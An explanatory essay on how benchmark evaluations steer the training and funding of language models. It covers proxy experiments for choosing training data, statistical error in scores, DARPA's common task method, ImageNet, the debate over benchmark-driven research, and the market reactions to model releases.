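# How evaluations steer the scaling of language models, and what happens when they stop being informative

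## What an evaluation is and which decisions it feeds

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or token. Its abilities come from training on trillions of tokens rather than from hand-written rules, so its developers have to test it to find out what it can do. An evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about what a model can or will do, from an automatic quiz to a study with human users. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The practice goes back to government-funded speech research in the 1980s.

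The public sees benchmark scores mostly in product announcements, but developers use them much earlier and far more often. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training methods, Lambert says that benchmark numbers inform every training decision the course covers, including which version of a model ships. Wei, a researcher who has built benchmarks, goes further in the essay *Successful language model evals*, arguing that a key job of a team's leader is to dictate which evaluation the team should optimise.

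### One question and its score

MMLU, a benchmark that appears in almost every paper on language models, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question is what GDP per head was in the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices, and the options are about $300, $3k, $8k and $15k. A tester can either check whether the model assigns the highest probability to the right letter from A to D, or let the model write a reply, extract the letter and compare it with the answer key. Either way, the model's score on the benchmark is the share of questions it gets right. Random guessing would score about 25%. Lambert calls this question internet trivia more than intelligence, though he adds that MMLU tracked what models had learned from their training text quite well.

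MMLU accuracy is a downstream score, meaning a result on a task people care about. Developers also watch the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They can compute it on the same question, using the answer "About $3k", which is nine bytes long. If a model gives that string a probability of 1 in 512, its loss is nine bits, or one bit per byte. If a better model gives it 1 in 8, the loss is three bits, or a third of a bit per byte. The loss falls even if both models pick the wrong letter, which makes it useful for small models that do no better than guessing on the question.

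The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. It can affect the score more than anything else. Lambert cites one environment in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, where Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one built by hand for the purpose. He also describes three bugs in the software that ran the Chinese model Kimi K2. Fixing them raised the success rate of its calls to outside tools from under 20% to 99.9%, without any change to the model. A score therefore always reflects a model and a harness together, and two laboratories that report results on the same benchmark may have measured different things.

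### From trial runs to the next funding round

Most developers keep their decisions private, but the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about a model family it released in late 2025, including the data, the intermediate versions and the tests behind each choice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets readers follow one model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), from start to release.

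The team had a pool of about nine trillion tokens and had to decide how much web text, code, mathematics and academic writing to feed the model. It used proxy experiments, which are small training runs that stand in for the large one. It trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on three billion tokens in a different mixture, and measured their loss on the answers to a suite of benchmark questions. Then it fitted a formula predicting each task's loss from the mixture and picked the mixture with the lowest predicted average. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, commonly estimated as six per parameter per token. By that estimate, one trial run took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations and the large run about 10²⁴, some two million times as many. The chosen mixture was weighted heavily towards science and software. When the team tested its web-text part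 on one-billion-parameter models, the average result across 54 tasks improved, though 13 tasks got worse.

The team then began pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It ran for about 45 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. During those weeks, the team had to decide whether to let the run continue or step in. A half-trained model's scores are poor evidence for that decision because they depend heavily on the learning rate, a setting that changes as training proceeds. To work around this, the team averaged four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken 1,000 steps apart and tested the averaged model.

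A shorter stage followed on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and the team used the tests to decide which sources to include. For mathematics alone, it considered 25 sources, ran 80 small trials and kept five. It also deliberately tried two unbalanced mixtures. The one heavy in mathematics and code scored 60.8 on the mathematics tests and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science. The one heavy in general question answering scored 27.5 and 78.1 on the same tests, and the final mixture scored 57.3 and 77.4. These scores show how much of one ability is lost to gain another, but choosing a mixture still requires someone to decide what the model is for.

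In later training, the developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason at length before it answers. The team trained four candidates in parallel with different learning rates, then spent about half a day testing, merging and confirming the results. It also asked the candidates informal questions. After the first release, the team continued its best run for 21 more days on 224 chips, which would cost roughly $226,000 at the two dollars per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use elsewhere. The score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but the score on a test of chat quality fell by about five points. Scores were still climbing when the team stopped for lack of compute. While the team developed its recipe for this stage on a smaller model, testing took between 10 and 20% of the compute budget.

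Before release, a developer wants to know whether a model's gains are real or whether months of using the same tests to guide development have fitted the model to those tests. The usual check is a held-out test set, which nobody consults during development. The Olmo team reserved four benchmarks and did not run them on the model until after its release. On the mathematics tests that guided development, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9, against 49.3 for Marin, an open model of the same size from Stanford. On the held-out mathematics test, Olmo scored 29.6 and Marin 26.7. The tests differ in content and difficulty, so the drop in Olmo's lead from 13 points to three proves little by itself. But the team had generated new training problems modelled on the training examples of one of its development benchmarks, and one would expect that to produce a larger lead on the development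 tests.

At this point, developers of the most capable models also decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop.

The Olmo record ends at release, but a commercial developer then shows its scores to customers and to investors, who must decide how much to commit to the next, larger model. Investors see less than the developer did. According to Lambert, laboratories work to improve their scores on about 50 priority evaluations, publish results from part of the public suite at the end, and do not disclose which public tests they tuned for. It is harder to document how much weight investors give the scores than how a team picks a learning rate.

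### How much of a lead is chance

Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 90%. On another 500 questions of the same kind it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool and works out how far a score on the draw is likely to lie from the score on the pool. For a share p of right answers on n independent questions, the standard error is

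√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.09/500) ≈ 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 87.4% to 92.6%.

If a rival model answers 455 questions correctly, it leads by five questions, or one percentage point. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 1.9 points. The 95% interval for the lead therefore runs from −2.6 to +4.6 points, so the result is compatible with a real lead of four points or a real deficit of two. At these scores, the test would need roughly 6,600 questions for the interval around a one-point lead to exclude zero.

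Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which takes little extra work. Two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so this method removes some of the variation they share. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.3 points and the number of questions needed to about 3,300. A difference of five questions out of 500, or one point, is still smaller than that standard error. Another correction increases the standard error when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and questions on the same passage are not independent. When Miller allowed for this with real data, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

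Training adds randomness that none of this covers. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Scores ranged over 1.7 points depending only on which checkpoint was tested. Scores also change when a test is repeated on a finished model. Ettinger and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a hard science benchmark, and 0.2 on MMLU. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two press releases as noise. But *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of models and finds that two thirds of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are statistically significant and a third are not.

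### Three questions about a score

The development of Olmo 3 suggests the testable hypothesis that developers and funders use evaluation results to allocate compute and money, so when a test becomes less informative, they keep spending, but with worse guidance. The lost information is the evaluation signal, the part of a score difference that reflects a real difference between models in what the decision-maker cares about.

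The claim may be wrong, or true only in some cases. Developers may notice a bad test and drop it. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, once a disagreement between GPT-4 and the answer key had become more likely to mean that the key was wrong. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one. Developers may also base decisions on other evidence, such as side-by-side comparisons by human users, which Lambert says laboratories reserve for what benchmarks cannot measure. How much such corrections help depends largely on whether developers make them before or after spending the money.

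Judging whether a test is still a good guide requires asking whether its score is accurate, whether the score ranks the models correctly, and whether that ranking matters for the decision. People often treat these as one question.

Heineman and colleagues show that a benchmark can allow accurate forecasts of a model's score but be poor at predicting which of two models will be better, and vice versa. They used a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a score to model size, data or compute, to forecast how a 13-billion-parameter model would do on SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations. The forecast missed by 0.4%. On the same benchmark, they used 150-million-parameter models to predict which of two training sets would produce the better one-billion-parameter model, and were right for 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler science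 questions, the forecast missed by 5.3%, but the small models ranked 93% of pairs correctly. The forecast error on ARC Easy doesn't matter much to someone choosing between two training sets, who needs only the order, but someone checking a model against a capability threshold needs an accurate score.

A ranking can also be correct without helping a customer choose a model. In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week. The gaps on the headline benchmarks were tiny and, in Lambert's view, did not show which model to use. People found the differences by working with both models on long tasks. Adding questions to the benchmarks would have reduced the standard error, but customers would still have learned little about those differences.

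Tests lose their value in several ways. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, usually because they all score near the maximum. It is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, so that the model can answer from memory. Developers who train towards a particular test can raise the score by more than they improve the underlying ability. When developers report results selectively, outsiders see only what the developers chose to show. Questions with wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording penalise good answers and sometimes reward bad ones. A test can also lack construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures.

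## How test results came to direct research money

In the 1960s, the people who paid for research on speech and translation had no agreed way to tell whether it was working. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, told them it was not. In 1966 he led a government committee on machine translation, which concluded that the United States already had enough human translators. The committee found that people took longer to read machine translations than human ones and understood less, even after an editor had corrected the text. It advised the government to support linguistics as a science and to pay for better ways of measuring translation quality.

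Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, this time writing alone. He compared the field's appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He also called its work "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers would build an elaborate system, it would fail for obscure reasons, and nobody would learn anything definite from the failure.

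The 1966 report all but ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recount in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022). DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a speech programme until the mid-1970s and then stopped for about ten years. Mark Liberman, a linguist who once worked at Bell Labs, dates the gap from 1975 to 1986 and attributes it to Pierce's criticisms.

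Other parts of artificial intelligence kept their funding for longer, and their funders did not rely on tests. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes this period using 45 interviews and archives. DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million in 1963 and continued to grant two to three million dollars a year to a few elite groups, with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how confidently a researcher presented it and how other grantees reacted. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember this as "patient money". One recalled that the performance measure amounted to astonishment that a machine could do such a thing at all.

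### The common task method

DARPA returned to speech recognition around 1986. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, a programme manager who made evaluation the centre of the new programme. In Koch and Peterson's slightly different account, another manager, Allen Sears, proposed the idea in 1985 as a way to measure the return on a small budget, and Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987.

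In what became known as the common task method, several teams worked on the same problem with the same data. DARPA fixed the measure of success in advance, which for speech was the share of words a system transcribed correctly. A neutral party, usually the government's standards institute, NIST, then scored every system on recordings that no team had heard. Afterwards the teams met at a workshop, where each had to explain what it had changed and how much the change had helped, so that the others could copy it.

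In the first contest, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical system from the company BBN. BBN's system estimated the most probable sequence of words behind a stretch of sound, and it won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, it won clearly. A BBN scientist told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering", partly because earlier computers were too slow to show what it could do. Everybody knew the measure was crude, since it ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning, but it settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

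Liberman thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at that time. Pierce had warned that glamour and deceit blinded funders, and a neutral score on unseen recordings left little room for either. According to the abstract of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, AAAS (2011), the evaluations began "as an attempt to ensure against fraud". Programme managers could also plot error rates by year and show the chart to whoever controlled the budget.

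The researchers were less pleased, and one complained that being tested was like being back in first grade. But once they had the data and the scoring rule, they could run the test themselves, and people who had objected to two official evaluations a year were soon evaluating their own systems every hour. They could change one thing, look at the score, and keep the change if it helped. Groups without any DARPA money joined in because they gained so much from taking part. The trial runs behind Olmo 3 follow the same practice with a much larger budget.

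There is better evidence that testing brought the money back than that testing by itself made the research better. A summary by AAAI, the main American association for AI research, of a 2020 article by Liberman and Wayne lists strong multi-year funding, larger datasets and faster computers alongside the common task method as reasons for the progress. DARPA used the method in all its language programmes from the mid-1980s on, so there is no programme without such testing to compare them with. Liberman and Wayne had also helped to build or run the system they described.

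The method also needed more data than any participant could supply. DARPA therefore paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992, on condition that it eventually support itself from fees. Through the consortium, a small university group could work on the same material as a large company. Thirty years later, according to Cieri and colleagues, the consortium's catalogue held more than 900 collections in 107 language varieties.

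### ImageNet and the arrival of private money

Benchmarks soon spread to researchers who had no connection with DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers fitted a method to one part of a dataset, the training data, and ranked methods by their accuracy on the other part, the test data. This arrangement kept Wayne's shared data and fixed measure but not his neutral scorer, so anyone could run a method on the test data as often as they liked. Koch and Peterson write that, over time, a record score became almost a requirement for publication at the leading conferences.

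ImageNet, a contest held from 2010 to 2017 in which programs identified the objects in photographs, changed the direction of the field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every competitor by more than ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but graphics chips let its makers go from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million, and ImageNet provided 1.3 million labelled images to train it on. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, if it had accepted them at all. Neural networks carried a stigma, and it took a striking result on a test that everyone understood to change people's minds.

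Companies acted on the result. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network, to start a laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By 2022, the organisations that had set the tasks in Wayne's time no longer supplied most of the money. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government was spending a little over $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

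Language models made it even easier to spend on scale. Their training text needs no human labels, so developers could enlarge the data along with the model. Scaling laws then seemed to make the outcome predictable. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) says that scaling became a comparatively low-risk way to improve scores.

### Did benchmarks produce a monoculture?

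Koch and Peterson think this success made the field's research less varied. They argue that in most sciences, peers judge a result slowly and on many grounds, including accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much it explains. A benchmark measures only accuracy, and does so quickly. When a career depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method. If that method also improves with more data and more chips, a company that owns both can raise its score by using more of them. A principal scientist at Apple told them that the gains from adding data and computation might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed" them, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

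One of their examples is the learning curve, a chart that plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Papers in the 1980s and 1990s often included one, and methods that learned from little data looked good on it. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these charts. A method that reaches 90% after a thousand examples looks the same in a table as one that needs a million, so researchers have less incentive to develop methods that need less data.

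To check whether research had narrowed, they counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 publications from 1993 to 2018. The number of papers on deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers, rose steeply from 2013. The numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, repeats the argument and Koch's list of problems caused by the preference for scale, including breaches of privacy and copyright, harm to underpaid data workers and high energy use.

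The count is good evidence that research narrowed, but weaker evidence that benchmarks were the reason. In Koch and Peterson's own history, benchmarks had dominated since the late 1980s, yet several families of methods prospered together for two decades because each was reasonably competitive on accuracy. Around 2012, graphics chips and large datasets became more available, and neural networks could exploit them better than rival methods could. Benchmarks then amplified this advantage. Koch and Peterson accept that these causes worked together, and decline to say whether the resulting monoculture is better or worse than ordinary basic research at producing knowledge.

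Lotfi and colleagues also describe how benchmarks delayed methods that they later helped to make dominant. Around 2000, support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting examples into classes, scored better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, so researchers reasonably moved to them. Neural networks did not yet have enough data or fast enough chips. In machine translation, neural systems existed by 1997 but lost to statistical ones for years. Lotfi and colleagues call this kind of loss a tax on ideas that do not score well yet. Developers who use present scores to choose what to scale face the same risk, because a test on today's hardware can rank two designs correctly and still mislead them about which would win with a hundred times the compute.

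### Why the rankings held up

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the familiar complaints about them, including that they narrow research and serve the interests of industry. He asks why they worked anyway. Researchers are supposed to keep test data locked away, but they put it on the internet and used it thousands of times, which by the textbook rules should have made benchmarks fail. His answer is that accuracy on one dataset rarely carries over to another, but the ranking of models usually does.

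He points first to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. Researchers often searched for promising designs on CIFAR-10 and then trained the best on ImageNet, much as developers of language models now use small trial runs. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10. Popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet, despite the dataset's small size and heavy use.

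ImageNet passed a similar check. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. In the main comparison, accuracy fell by 11 to 14%, a serious failure for anyone who needs to know how often a model is right, but the ranking barely changed. On an easier version of the new test, which counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, none of the thirteen highest-ranked models moved by more than one place.

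Because a repeat of ImageNet still resembles ImageNet, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a dataset as different from the original as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each. They excluded every ImageNet class, took pictures from a crawl of the web, and chose them by the similarity between caption and class name, with no human checking. They then trained from scratch nine well-known designs, ranging from AlexNet to much more recent networks, and gave each the same budget for adjusting its settings. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ran from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so on both datasets the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet.

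This is strong evidence that the choice of pictures did not decide which designs won. However, Salaudeen and Hardt note that earlier researchers found less consistent rankings on some small, older datasets, although the correlation with ImageNet was still strong. Another position paper, *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which the winner depends more on the test set than on the method. These findings may all hold, because the nine designs span about a decade of progress and differ by many points, whereas a lottery is most likely between designs from the same period that score within a point of each other, where chance is large relative to the gap.

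The replications do not answer Koch and Peterson either. Salaudeen and Hardt changed the data but kept accuracy as the criterion. They also chose designs that had already become popular, so their experiment left out any approach that researchers had abandoned because it scored badly. Quite possibly, any large set of photographs would have favoured the same networks, and a field that also rewarded networks for needing less data or being easier to explain would have developed different ones. Hardt's finding is more useful to a developer who wants accuracy and has plenty of chips, but I expect Koch and Peterson's worry to matter more to a government that funds basic research.

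Hardt does not extend the defence to language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed text, so a weaker model may have been better prepared for the test. Developers also now combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates a problem familiar from voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models then join the ranking, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2. B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way.

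### What scores do to investment

Rankings of language models are less stable, but they now reach many more funders. Hardt writes that technology executives cite their company's MMLU score in presentations to shareholders, though he gives no example. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the chat ranking Arena and of testing rules that favoured some developers, also assumes that benchmarks heavily influence funding decisions.

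On 27 January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. The Chinese company DeepSeek had claimed that its model R1 matched OpenAI's o1, scoring 79.8% against 79.2% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had also reportedly spent less than $6 million on training, with hardware limited by US export controls. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), which proposes recording test results on a blockchain, concludes that the benchmark claims triggered the sell-off.

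R1's lead of 0.6 points on AIME is worthless as evidence that it was better at mathematics. The test has only 30 questions a year, so by the formula in the previous section a score near 80% has a standard error of up to about seven points. Investors had better reason to care that the two models were roughly equal and that one was apparently cheap, because developers who can train good models cheaply may buy fewer chips. The timing also suggests that the scores alone were not decisive, since the market would probably then have reacted sooner. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) dates the release of R1 to 20 January and the market's recognition of it to a week later. The scores were probably necessary for the panic, since nobody would have worried about a cheap model that performed badly, but the price and the public attention must also have been major causes.

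Higher scores do not always attract more money to larger models. In this case, a good test result reduced the value of the company that sells the hardware used for scaling.

Few studies measure how test scores affect investment, and the closest ones measure the effect of model releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bond yields around 30 major releases by four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. So at least some investors seem to distinguish an impressive model from a routine one. But a release comes with a product, a price, demonstrations and press coverage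 as well as scores, so the falls can't be attributed to scores alone. Bond yields are also only indirect evidence of how decisions to fund particular training runs are made.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* applies a similar design to share prices, separating 29 frontier release events from 36 events in which other developers launched notable models. Both kinds of launch bring publicity and a new product, so a difference in the market's reaction would point towards capability as the cause. It would not isolate the effect of the score, which would be better tested by cases where the score changed but the model did not, such as when a developer corrects a published result.

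Without such evidence, modellers have to assume the link. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of developers, benchmarks, customers and funders, separates assumptions based on published data from those that are stipulated. The rule that capital responds to scores and sentiment is one of the stipulated ones.

Developers also fund some of the tests. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark that outsiders use to compare its models with those of its rivals. This need not bias the results. But Wayne's funders trusted the scores largely because the scorer had no stake in who won, and people need another reason to trust a benchmark that depends on a competitor for its budget.

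### Revenue as a rival guide

This account may overstate the importance of benchmarks. Companies may now decide how much to spend by looking at what customers use and pay for. Commercial funders have revenue as evidence, which DARPA lacked in 1986. Revenue reflects whether a model is useful to somebody, which no fixed set of questions measures directly. Lotfi and colleagues note that venture capital and large technology companies drive today's AI development and favour work that can pay off soon. They also judge that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026, which gives investors another reason to rely on other evidence.

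The argument is persuasive about the size of the budget, but much less so about how the company spends it. A company with paying customers can finance a larger training run, or borrow for it, whatever its model scores on a mathematics test. But revenue arrives after the developer has trained and sold the model, so it cannot help a team choose between two mixtures of training data this week. Revenue also depends on price, marketing and existing customer relationships, and a team cannot tell from a rise in sales which change to the model helped. A start-up with no product yet, much like the speech researchers of 1986, has to show its backers something other than revenue.

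Revenue also depends partly on scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates customers who choose a model based partly on leaderboards and partly on their own experience of its quality. If real customers behave like this, an investor who follows revenue is still indirectly following benchmarks. How much weight customers give to each is again an assumption of the simulation.

The same model includes a second route by which customers can influence research. Developers learn what users need, and the reliability of that knowledge rises with the product budget B according to

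quality = 1/(1 + e^(−3(B − 0.5)))

In the model's units, a budget of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.5, and a budget of 1 raises it to about 0.82. The simulation caps reliability at 0.40 for the open-source developer. These numbers are design choices, not evidence about actual companies, but the difference they represent is plausible. A firm with many paying users can observe what goes wrong in those users' work and depend less on public tests, while a group like the one behind Olmo, without a comparable customer base, has to rely on benchmarks for much longer. If so, benchmarks matter more to some developers than to others, and it would be premature to conclude that revenue has replaced them overall.

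### Do capability benchmarks speed up the race?

If scores attract money, someone who builds a hard new benchmark to warn the public may also help developers move faster. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) raised this question in a February forum post, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" means expected value). He listed the benefits as better forecasts, early warning, knowing which defences to build, and the measuring tools needed to verify an international treaty. The drawback he listed was faster development. He was unsure about the effect on investment, since a disappointing result can reduce enthusiasm as easily as a good one can increase it.

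Another participant, MichaelDickens, thought acceleration was by far the biggest downside. He said a benchmark could speed up progress by making it more visible, which encourages investment, and by helping companies learn how to build more capable systems. He also doubted the benefit, saying that people with real power have ignored worrying results before and that politicians probably respond more to obvious abilities, such as writing good code, than to test scores. A third contributor, NickLaing, added that a clear target gives companies a top ranking to compete for, and guessed that the overall effect was negative unless a benchmark contributed to a slowdown or a change of policy.

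None of them offered data, but the history gives the worry some support. Wayne's evaluations brought money back to a field that had lost it, and researchers used them to improve their systems hour by hour. If Wilson is right about ImageNet, a benchmark brought the acceptance of neural networks forward by years. Before these tests, though, funders had no reason to trust speech researchers, and most of the field had no reason to trust neural networks. Large developers today have plenty of money and many tests, so one more public benchmark will probably speed them up less than ImageNet sped up the field in 2012. It may speed them up more if it covers an ability they have not yet learned to measure, but a warning would also be most useful for such abilities.

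## Choosing what to scale from small experiments

A developer planning a large training run has to choose the training text. It must decide which sources to use, how strictly to remove duplicates, and whether to keep every page or only those that a quality filter rates highly. Researchers call a complete set of these choices a data recipe. To find out which recipe gives the best model, a team has to train a model on each one and compare the results, but doing that at full size would multiply the project's largest cost by the number of recipes.

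Teams rely on proxy experiments, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. In the simplest version, they train one small model on each recipe, keeping the number of parameters, the amount of text and the settings the same. They test all the models on the same benchmarks, then train the large model on the recipe whose small model did best. Heineman and colleagues say the Allen Institute routinely chooses model designs and training methods this way, as well as data. The largest trial runs for Olmo 3 used models with one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

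A team that works this way trains only the winning recipe at full size, so it never learns whether a rejected recipe would have done better.

### Training the losers too

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison by also training models on the rejected options, at a size small enough to make this feasible. They collected 25 data recipes. Some were well-known web collections such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others were variants of a single collection, such as one without its computer code or one without its Reddit posts. Others kept only the top 10 or 20% of pages according to a filter, or blended two collections in different proportions.

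DataDecide trained models on each of 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million parameters to about one billion. It repeated each run with three random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of the training text, for a total of 1,050 models. Each run was planned for 100 tokens per parameter, but the repeat runs below the largest size stopped early. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1.6 million at two dollars an hour. DataDecide ranked the recipes by the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, across all three seeds. It treated this ranking as correct and tested how well the smaller models could predict it.

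The measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of recipes for which the small models pick the one that wins at the large scale. Write y for a recipe's score at the target size, ŷ for the score predicted from small models, and P for the set of all pairs of recipes A and B. Then

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

The bracket equals 1 if both differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Suppose small models score 41, 40 and 38 on recipes A, B and C, and large models score 55, 56 and 50. The small models rank A against C and B against C correctly but reverse A and B, so decision accuracy is two thirds.

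Twenty-five recipes make 300 pairs. Ranking the recipes by the scores of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the pairs in the right order. That left about 60 pairs wrong, while random guessing would get about 150 wrong. Each run at this size took about 2% of the compute of a target run, so all 25 together took about half the compute of one target run.

How much the 60 errors matter depends on which pairs they involve. In the three-recipe example, the wrong choice lowers the score by only one point because A and B are close, and close pairs are also the easiest to get wrong. But decision accuracy weights every pair equally, while a team scales only one recipe. A ranking that gets 80% of pairs right could place the best recipe first or fourth.

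Some of the errors are also due to chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that when they repeated a billion-parameter run with different seeds, the scores could have a standard deviation of up to two points. If the standard deviation were only one point and recipe A were truly one point better than B, a single run of each would still put B ahead about 24% of the time, even if the trial and target models were the same size.

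Decisions improved by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. It made little difference whether the compute went into a finished small model or an unfinished larger one, so a team can stop its trial runs early without making much worse decisions.

### Signal and noise

The 80% figure is for the average of ten benchmarks, and individual benchmarks behaved very differently. ARC Easy, the simpler set of science questions, ranked the recipes consistently with 100,000 times less compute. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, was uninformative until the trial models passed a certain size, and then began to improve. BoolQ, the yes-or-no test that the Olmo team later dropped, ranked the recipes better than chance only when the trial models were partly trained versions of the target models.

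A benchmark can rank two recipes only if the gap between their scores is larger than the variation between runs of the same recipe. Magnusson and colleagues found that MMLU met this condition because its scores varied little between runs, and ARC Easy because its scores differed widely between recipes.

Heineman and colleagues turned this observation into a number that a team can calculate before trusting a benchmark. They take a group of models trained with similar compute and define

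signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

They then take the last few checkpoints of a single training run and define

noise = standard deviation of the scores / mean score

The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores across models divided by how much a single model's score varies towards the end of training. If 25 small models score between 36 and 42%, and each model's score varies by half a point, the ratio is about 6/0.5 = 12. If each score varies by a point and a half, the ratio is 4. Measuring noise this way takes almost no extra compute, because every run produces checkpoints anyway. The researchers checked whether it could substitute for repeating whole runs by training 20 more models, each with a billion parameters, using different starting parameters or data orders. The two measures of noise agreed closely across benchmarks.

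The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy on the DataDecide models, while signal or noise alone accounted for little of it. TriviaQA and SQuAD, two question-answering benchmarks, are clear exceptions. Their ratios on billion-parameter models are above 20, among the highest measured, but results from 150-million-parameter models gave the correct order for only 68% of pairs on TriviaQA and 60% on SQuAD. A high ratio means that a benchmark reliably separates models of one size, but their order can still change as the models grow.

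Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of raising the ratio, which should improve decisions if the ratio matters. The first was to discard noisy parts of a benchmark. Of MMLU's 57 subjects, the 16 with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. On a machine-generated benchmark, six subtasks did better than the whole benchmark by five points. The smaller tests were better guides here, even though having more questions usually reduces sampling error, as in Miller's formula. However, a team that keeps only the 16 subjects stops measuring the other 41, and it may care about some of them.

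They also suggest that a low ratio can be a sign of badly written questions. Earlier researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Picking 20 of the 57 subjects at random would include about seven of these error-prone subjects, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems.

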